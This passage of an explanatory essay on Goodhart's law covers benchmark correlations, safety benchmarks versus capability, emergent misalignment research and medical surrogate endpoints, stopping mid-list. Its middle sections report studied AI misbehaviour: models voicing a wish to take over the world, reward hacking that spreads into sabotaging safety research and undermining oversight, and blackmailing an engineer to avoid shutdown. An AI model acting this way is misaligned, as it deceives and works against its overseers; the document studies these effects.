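Krakauer also argues that, beyond the general factor, skills trade off against each other. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average was −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If the five remaining scores are equally variable, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The negative average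 is therefore poor evidence that better programming, say, comes at the expense of knowledge. The pairs that stay positive may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science correlate at 0.59 after the removal, so they seem to have something in common beyond overall ability.

### Correlations across models and the training of one model

A general factor across many models is weak evidence about the effects of training one of them for a higher score. Suppose ten old models average 40 on both law and mathematics, and ten new models average 80 on both. Within each group, the two scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance between the groups is 20² = 400 and the variance within them is 25, so the correlation across all twenty models is 400/425, or about 0.94. But among models of the same age, law scores don't predict mathematics scores, and training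 an old model on law might not improve its mathematics.

Newer models are usually larger and trained on more data. Krakauer also points out that language models learn from overlapping internet text and that laboratories optimize against known benchmarks. A well-funded laboratory can train its model separately for law, mathematics and programming, and beat its rivals at all three. The budget would then be the shared cause of the three scores, and a developer who spent everything on law would see no improvement in mathematics, however strongly the two scores correlated on a leaderboard.

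Several researchers have tried to remove the part of the general factor that comes from time or size:

- Across 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% after he subtracted the trend with release date.
- In Zhu's frontier snapshot, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date cut that factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so it may be zero.
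- Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, concluded that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that taking out the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation there from 0.64 to 0.48.

Much of the correlation remains after each correction, so the general factor probably does not just reflect newer models being better at everything. But the corrections are imprecise. Subtracting the trend with release date also removes real progress in general ability, as Zhu notes, and it does not remove the differences between rich and poor laboratories that release models in the same month. Even a perfect correction would not show that a single ability produces the scores, since many overlapping skills can produce the same pattern.

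Looking at what people did to the models is more helpful. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They split each model's performance into a general factor (roughly A), which affects answers on all six benchmarks, and a separate factor for each benchmark (roughly S). They estimated how each factor changes with model size and the kind of training, allowing for differences between the groups that submitted the models.

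| Difference between models | General factor | Factor specific to IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 |
| Instruction tuning | −0.22 | +1.82 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Instruction tuning, further training on examples of instructions and good responses, was associated with a large gain specific to IFEval and a slight loss in the general factor. It was also associated with a fall of 1.03 in the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of looser, story-like reasoning. A developer who wanted a higher IFEval score could make the model larger, which would also improve its other results, or use instruction tuning, which would raise the score much more directly but might slightly harm the rest.

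These comparisons are still between models that different people made for different purposes. Someone who tunes a model to follow instructions may have started from a weaker one. But Hardy and colleagues at least separate two ways of reaching a high score, which a plain correlation does not distinguish.

They also found that the mixture matters most at the top of the leaderboard. When they ranked models by the general factor instead, only one of the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. This looks like regressional Goodhart, with S accounting for the last few points of many leaders' scores.

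### Safety properties that rise with capability

Developers of AI systems also care about qualities that aren't abilities in the ordinary sense, such as honesty and resistance to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on benchmarks for these qualities rise with general capability. They computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

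| Quality (benchmark) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 to −0.53 |
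| Not repeating back the answer the user prefers (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are nearly capability tests.

The small model needs one change to accommodate these results. It assumed that A always raises Q, but the effect can be of any size and either sign:

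Q = cA + T.

c seems to be positive for truthfulness about common misconceptions, since a model that knows more repeats fewer of them. It is negative for the absence of dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows more biology also knows more of the biology that could help someone make a weapon. As with the chickens bred for weight, one change can help some qualities and harm others, so finding a shared cause doesn't show whether a given quality will improve or get worse.

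Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge of ethics improves with capability while a tendency to act ethically need not, though they warn against relying on this suggestion. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize which action is wrong, whereas the sycophancy test measures what it does when a user favours a particular answer. Chat training, in which people reward agreeable answers, can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy, because the correlation was almost the same (−0.66) among base models, which have not had chat training.

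Sometimes a quality appears to follow capability only because of how somebody scores it. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, combines two terms: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and a term that shrinks as answers become more reliably right. In the simplest case, with a single level of confidence c and an accuracy a, it is

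(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that always claims 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10, which is much better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models, while the calibration gap alone correlated at only 0.20. Anyone who used the Brier score to check for a spillover onto calibration would have found a large one, but most of it would have been accuracy counted twice.

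The paper dates from 2024, and its models included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind today's. It also compares models from many developers, so the doubts about age, size and shared data apply here too. A later study of one family of models avoids some of them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026), the question is how much effort a developer needs to bring a model up to a fixed safety target as the model gets larger. Canale assumes that for each risk r the effort follows

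B_r(N) = a_r N^α_r,

where N is the size of the model and α_r is an exponent to estimate. If α_r is below zero, larger models need less correction. If it is between zero and one, they need more, but the effort grows more slowly than the model.

Canale estimated the exponents on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range. For false answers the exponent was −0.05, so the effort needed to correct them would fall by about a fifth over the whole range. For risky dispositions that a model states about itself, it was 0.48, or about 11 times the effort. For sycophancy it was 0.89, or about 83 times the effort, but this estimate was too uncertain to classify. By the paper's rule, scaling helps with both false answers and stated dispositions because effort is measured against a budget proportional to model size, although only false answers became easier to correct in absolute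 terms.

As in the older study, truthfulness improves with size and sycophancy doesn't clearly improve. The newer study is preliminary and used one training method per risk. The exponents also seem to rise among the larger models, so the results may not hold at greater sizes. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

Canale's review of earlier work also finds that larger models do better on some measures and worse on others. In one family of models that process images, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Some studies found that larger models resist jailbreaks better, others found that they are easier to jailbreak, and one found no relation to size within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Resistance to jailbreaks probably depends more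 on safety training than on general competence.

### A free benefit, or a larger risk?

An optimistic reading of these findings is that firms competing to make models more capable will also make them safer in some ways. If more capable models make fewer factual and careless errors, users benefit even if nobody was working on safety. Ren and colleagues describe this as the default assumption and accept part of it. They argue that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and scores on it rise with capability, later models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will persist.

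They reply that better safety properties don't necessarily reduce overall risk, because capability also raises the potential for misuse. Suppose a model causes ten serious accidents a year and helps with two serious crimes, while a more capable successor causes four accidents and helps with nine crimes. Accidents fall by more than half, but the total rises from 12 to 13. Whether this happens with real models depends on how many people want to misuse them and how well safeguards work, neither of which the correlations measure.

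Ren and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", by which they mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and advertise the result as safety research. The gain in truthfulness would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence that the company had done anything about sycophancy or weapons.

They also object more broadly to arguing from first principles. They reprint Russell's passage on unconstrained variables in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments" and say that only measurement can show which safety properties are distinct from capability. The table gives them some support, because few people would have guessed all of its signs in advance. It is weaker evidence against Russell's argument, which concerns systems that optimize an incomplete objective very hard. A correlation among ordinary chat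 models doesn't show what would happen to truthfulness if a developer pushed one model's score as high as it would go.

The optimistic reading and the reply can both be right, because they concern different qualities. A developer who raises a model's general competence can expect more accurate answers with little extra effort, but she should also expect more dangerous knowledge unless she takes separate steps against it. She can measure that knowledge with a test like WMDP, then try to remove it or train the model to refuse to share it, much as dairy breeders began to select for fertility. Refusals help only to the extent that they withstand jailbreaks, and among the chat models of 2024, the more capable ones were, if anything, slightly worse at withstanding them.

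## A shared cause: the character of a trained model

Researchers can look for a shared cause more directly than by comparing many models if they train one model on one narrow behaviour and test what else changes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

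### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means they trained a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. The set consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply containing code that an attacker could exploit (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data.

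The fairer estimate of the rate is 6%, which Schreiber and Goldstein give for 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. They also give 20% for eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, such as showing flawed programs to a class. The result with secure code means that fine-tuning on programming isn't enough to cause the harm. The educational result is more revealing because those replies also contained insecure code, but writing it for a class implies a helpful programmer, whereas giving it to a customer without a warning implies a careless or malicious one.

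In the small model, M is how closely the trained model's replies match the training examples, and Q is decent conduct on other subjects. The shared cause, A, would be something like a character that doesn't mind harming the user. Increasing A raises M and lowers Q, so c is negative in Q = cA + T.

### Why a few examples could shift a character

In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed an explanation called the persona selection model. A language model first learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, so it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can then change which character the model imitates, so its behaviour changes everywhere, not only on that task. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that Marks and colleagues say it is still unknown how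 much of a model's behaviour this explains.

A calculation shows why the educational purpose could matter so much. Suppose a model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a conscientious assistant over a malicious one, and the malicious assistant is twice as likely as the conscientious one to give a reply with an unannounced security flaw. Each training example with such a reply then doubles the odds of the malicious assistant. After 14 examples, those odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 and favour the malicious assistant by about 1.6 to 1.

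If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both characters are about equally likely to supply it. Each example then multiplies the odds between them by 1, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. A reply that the conscientious character is more likely to give shifts the odds toward that character.

The odds calculation explains why the direction of the change should depend on how much more likely one character is than another to give the reply, not on whether the reply would be harmful in another setting. Fine-tuning doesn't literally compute these odds, though, and most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless after fine-tuning on thousands of examples.

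### Finding the character inside the model

A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is another list of the same length, describing a pattern in which some numbers rise while others fall. If a direction corresponds to sarcasm, the activations lie further along it when the text is sarcastic. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, a technique called steering, to see how the answers change.

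Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for directions behind emergent misalignment. They first showed that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also causes it, so the effect is not specific to code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and theirs had 2.1 million. The search had three steps:

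- They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features that had strengthened most.
- They added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the answers stayed coherent.
- They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to work out what each represented.

One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others related to sarcasm and satire. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The weakening result is more important because weakening the feature could only help if the fine-tuned models were relying on it. Strengthening a feature artificially might produce bad answers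 through a mechanism that fine-tuning never uses.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models whose parameters are public. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in normal models and lowered it to close to normal in misaligned ones. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

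Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, describes one that is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Weakening many of the protective features, however, did little to make the original model malicious.

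Anthropic's persona vectors start from the other end, with a trait that someone names in advance. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it).

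Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in cruel answers and (1, 2) in ordinary ones. The vector for cruelty, v, would be the difference, (2, −1). Steering replaces activations h with h + αv, so with α = −0.5, activations of (3, 1) become (2, 1.5), halfway to the ordinary average. Developers can also monitor movement along v during training as a warning that the trait is growing.

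Wang and colleagues found the damage surprisingly easy to undo. They took the GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on 120 secure ones, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on 120 correct answers about health instead reduced them to 0.5%. But the model fine-tuned on health answers still wrote insecure code more often afterwards than the one fine-tuned on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated area seem to have restored the model's general character while leaving more of its specific habit of writing insecure code.

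"Character" is a loose name for whatever changed. Wang and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. If the models varied only along a single scale from good to evil, the kind of bad data should matter less. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

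### Cheating as a source of other bad conduct

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward by cheating on the check, much as GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. If reward hacking also changes the model's character, S is no longer harmless to Q.

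Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study. The researchers first trained the models on documents about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the hacks worked. The models learned to use the hacks, and at about the same point in training they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety research.

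*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same timing in a separate experiment. Misalignment rose clearly when a model started to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning alone caused the rise.

The spread isn't always so broad. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no malicious answers on their main test. But it deceived users and undermined oversight more than before, and the toxic persona feature was more active.

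MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that describing the hacks as acceptable during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to hack under such a prompt scored about as well on alignment as models that never did. This fits the odds calculation, because a conscientious assistant might also use a shortcut if the instructions allowed it.

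Permission seems to work only when it is in the training prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* also tried training a model beforehand on documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model stated this belief and defended it in debate, but the documents did not protect it when it later learned to hack.

Inoculation doesn't remove the trained behaviour, so a developer who wants honest solutions still has to fix the check. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, but add that suitable prompts could bring back much of the bad behaviour.

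### Narrow training on good conduct

If training on bad medical advice can make a model worse in general, training on good medical advice might make it better. Jagadeesh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested this by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations in which a grader rewarded good conduct, such as admitting uncertainty. A comparison model was trained on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation.

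The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It improved by only 3.7 points on a test of general misalignment, and that gain could have been due to chance.

The model trained on conversations from twelve domains instead of one did better on 44 of 53 tests, by 9.1 points on average. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were significant. In a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding good conduct improved results on seven. As with the insecure code, the subject of the training data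 mattered less than what the replies implied about the model.

A model can look better behaved just by refusing more, and the trained model's refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Users got better answers, with the small drawback of more refusals.

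The same paper shows that correlations across models can reveal little about the effects of training. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests correlated at only 0.107 on average, far below the correlations between capability benchmarks. Someone who looked only at that number would have predicted that training one kind of good conduct would barely affect others. Developers may fix problems with honesty, cheating and flattery at different times and by different methods, which would hide a common cause.

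In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters. Before safety training, more than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 good replies to requests of one kind, either harassment or illegal acts. On a broad safety test, the rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points even for the worst of the resulting models.

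A general habit of refusing could explain part of that gain, but it wouldn't explain why the models also picked up the ethical theories behind the good replies. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote those replies according to different theories. A model trained on consequentialist replies about harassment agreed more with statements that judge acts by their results, and less with statements about fixed moral rules. The version trained to defer to humans took on its intended outlook less clearly.

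### Examples, reasons and stories

Rewarding good conduct doesn't always spread. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the harmful action:

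| Added training data | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

The last kind of data was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on it gave the best results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but didn't improve results on the broader assessment. This resembles studying leaked exam questions, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

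Documents about good character can also help, even though they contain no examples of the model answering anyone. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have. The model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

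Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of invented documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. On questions about situations the documents covered, this model picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On topics the documents did not cover, the rates were 6% with the documents and 40% without. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

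Tice and colleagues also report results that fit less well. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the topics the documents covered, but had no effect on other topics. After the same chat and safety training, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one that wasn't. Documents about good AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model later trained on narrowly harmful data, so whatever they improved was apparently easy to override. All these results come from questions with two possible answers, which are weaker evidence about conduct than a long task would be.

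### Is the effect large and reliable?

Emergent misalignment appears far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more did so in one run.

The same study did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a new set of 240 prompts. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger. Wang and colleagues got more misalignment by training on bad advice, and they cite Turner and colleagues, whose models reached 40% misalignment with only 14 billion parameters. So the failures to reproduce the effect in smaller models probably reflect the training data as well as model size.

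Another worry is that AI models grade most of the answers. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models grade the same 100 completions, agreement was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so any single rate is uncertain. This is less of a problem for comparisons, because the same judge grades the models trained on secure and insecure code. Some differences are also clear without careful grading. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, one model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

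The timing of misalignment is a more serious objection to a shared cause. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during training and found that, in the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment was statistically detectable. They conclude that overtraining causes the effect and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping training earlier.

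If a model had to become malicious to write insecure code, it should have become malicious as it learned the task. Instead, it seems to have first learned the task in a way that hardly affected its character, which changed only when training continued. But a change can begin before a test detects it. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misalignment scores were still zero. Early stopping is useful to developers, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

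Schreiber and Goldstein also found that better-aligned models lost more, and they suggest that training on insecure code gradually removes earlier safety training instead of creating a bad character. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

### What determines the sign

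Rewarding inaccurate or unsafe health advice made models worse in unrelated areas, and rewarding careful health advice made them better. A shared cause can spread harm as readily as benefit, so a developer can't predict the direction of the effect just from knowing that she is training on health advice. She needs to ask what sort of character would give the rewarded reply in that situation. If a deceitful character is more likely than an honest one to give it, she should expect harm elsewhere, even if the reply looks harmless.

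The answer depends on associations that the model learned from text, which can be unexpected. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that associates compassion with being unprofessional. Rewarding it for a professional tone could unintentionally make it less compassionate, even though the reward doesn't measure compassion.

How far a trained behaviour spreads also depends on how close the training context is to the model's usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught a model to hack rewards while it played a role called Competitor. They measured a gap that is larger when the behaviour stays confined to the role, and it was 34.6 points. When they trained the model to respond in that role much as it normally does before teaching it to hack rewards, the gap was 2.0 points, so almost all of the behaviour spread beyond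 the role.

Developers may be able to predict part of this before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

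## A measure that is itself a cause of the goal

When a shared cause links a measure to a quality, someone can raise the measure without changing the quality. This seems impossible if the measure itself causes the goal, as when a health official uses reminders or home visits to get more children vaccinated.

But suppose she staffs the home visits with nurses from a ward for newborn babies. Measles falls as expected, but more newborns die. If her goal is fewer child deaths, the vaccinations help but moving the nurses does harm, so total deaths could rise or fall. Even when M causes G, raising M is sure to improve G only if the action that raises M doesn't affect G in some other way.

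### Effects that bypass the measure

Let a be the effect of an action on M, and b the effect of one more unit of M on G. Let c be the direct effect, meaning whatever the action does to G without going through M. If all the effects are linear, then

change in G = a × b + c.

Suppose a drug raises M by 1, each unit of M improves patients' health by 0.5, and the drug's toxicity reduces their health by 0.8. The change in health is 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so patients are worse off even though the drug raises M and raising M improves health. A second drug with the same effect on M and no toxicity would improve their health by 0.5, but a doctor who looked only at M couldn't tell the two drugs apart.

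The net effect also depends on whether the direct harm grows with the dose. For drugs meant to prolong life, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes a risk of death that is independent of M from one that rises in proportion to the benefit. If the toxicity stays at −0.8 whatever the dose, a dose that raises M by 2 has a net effect of 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so raising M further turns a loss into a gain. If the toxicity doubles along with the effect on M, the loss doubles to −0.6.

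Medical researchers face this problem whenever they use a surrogate endpoint, a quantity they measure in a trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, explain that researchers usually do this because the real outcome is expensive to measure, requires an invasive procedure or takes years to appear. They give two examples from the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. It approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug reduced visible plaque in the brain, but according to Hsiao and colleagues, later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

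The Jardiance result doesn't prove that lower glucose prevented the deaths. A direct effect can help as well as harm, and the drug might have protected the heart in some other way. In that case, another drug that lowered glucose by the same amount might not prevent any deaths.

### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to the worst case, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the true outcome. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed for a good surrogate.

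Later writers often use the term more loosely. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the surrogate and the outcome be associated, not that one cause the other. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele explained in 2013 that, on this looser definition, the paradox can arise in three ways. One is a direct effect that opposes the benefit through M, as with the toxic drug.

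Another is confounding, in which something else affects both M and G and so creates a misleading correlation. Suppose that patients who walk more in the week after surgery recover faster, but mainly because they had milder operations. Let A be the mildness of the operation and M = A + S the amount of walking, where A and S are independent and each has a variance of 0.5. Walking itself strains the stitches a little, so recovery is

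G = 2A − 0.3M.

The covariance of M and G is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. Since M has a variance of 1, patients who walk one unit more recover 0.7 units better on average. But a nurse who persuades everyone to walk one unit more makes their recovery 0.3 units worse. In ordinary causal Goodhart, the extra walking would have no effect on recovery.

VanderWeele's remaining case is a lack of transitivity, where the treatment improves M in one group of people but M affects G in another. In a hypothetical example, the treatment is a sleeping pill, M is hours of sleep, and G is the score on an alertness test the next day. For 80% of people, the pill adds an hour of sleep, but they already slept enough, so their score doesn't change. The other 20% have trouble breathing at night. The pill makes them sleep an hour less, and each hour of sleep adds 2 points to their score.

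The pill lowers average alertness, even though it has no direct effect on alertness and nothing confounds the relation between sleep and alertness. It raises average sleep by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 hours, and an extra hour of sleep adds 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points of alertness on average. Multiplying these averages gives a predicted gain of 0.24 points. But alertness doesn't change in the larger group and falls by 2 points in the smaller one, so the average changes by 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 points.

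The calculation goes wrong because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If a, b and c differ from person to person, then

average change in G = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b) + mean(c).

In the example, the covariance is −0.64 because the people who gain sleep are the ones who don't need it, so the overall effect is 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.4. A researcher can estimate mean(a) by giving the pill to a random half of a group. She can't compute the covariance directly, because she can't observe the same person on the same night with and without the pill. If her trial measures only sleep, she won't see that the overall effect is negative.

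### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results appeared between 1989 and 1991. After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with more of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs could suppress them, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

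The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six early beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose early beats the drugs suppressed. They then gave a random half of these patients either encainide or flecainide and the rest a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months per patient, because too many patients on the drugs were dying.

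| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In total, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on the placebo (also reported in NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one additional death for every 21 people treated.

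In the preliminary phase, the drugs suppressed early beats in every patient who entered the comparison, so a was probably positive for nearly everyone. If fewer early beats never harmed anyone, b was zero or positive for everyone. The product a × b then can't be negative for any patient, and neither can its average. So a pattern like that of the sleeping pill is unlikely to account for the deaths, and a harmful direct effect is the most plausible explanation.

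Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one possible explanation for the additional deaths in CAST. The drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In a heart with scarred muscle, a slower signal can more easily travel in a circle and set off the same tissue again, which can cause a fatal rhythm. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular rhythms, as this explanation predicts. Lane and Tinker also mention that reduced blood supply and a build-up of the drug may have contributed, and nobody has settled the question.

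CAST doesn't show that early beats are harmless. The trial measured only the total, a × b + c, so a larger harm from the drugs could have outweighed a moderate benefit from suppressing the beats. The trial also doesn't show what the drugs do to other patients. The 2026 review argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result from people with a past heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. Both b and c can differ between patient groups, so the harm might be smaller or absent in some.

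D-sotalol, which works on a different part of the heart's electrical system, also raised deaths. In the SWORD trial, which Lane and Tinker describe, 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on a placebo. These patients also had weakened hearts and a past heart attack. The doses prolonged the heart's electrical recovery to a degree that Lane and Tinker say would be inconceivable in a modern trial.

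### When a better measure does guarantee a better outcome

In 2002 the statisticians Wang and Taylor gave three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let μ₁(m) be the average outcome among treated people whose measure is m, and let μ₀(m) be the same average among untreated people. The conditions are:

- among treated people, the average outcome never gets worse as the measure rises, so μ₁(m) does not fall as m increases;
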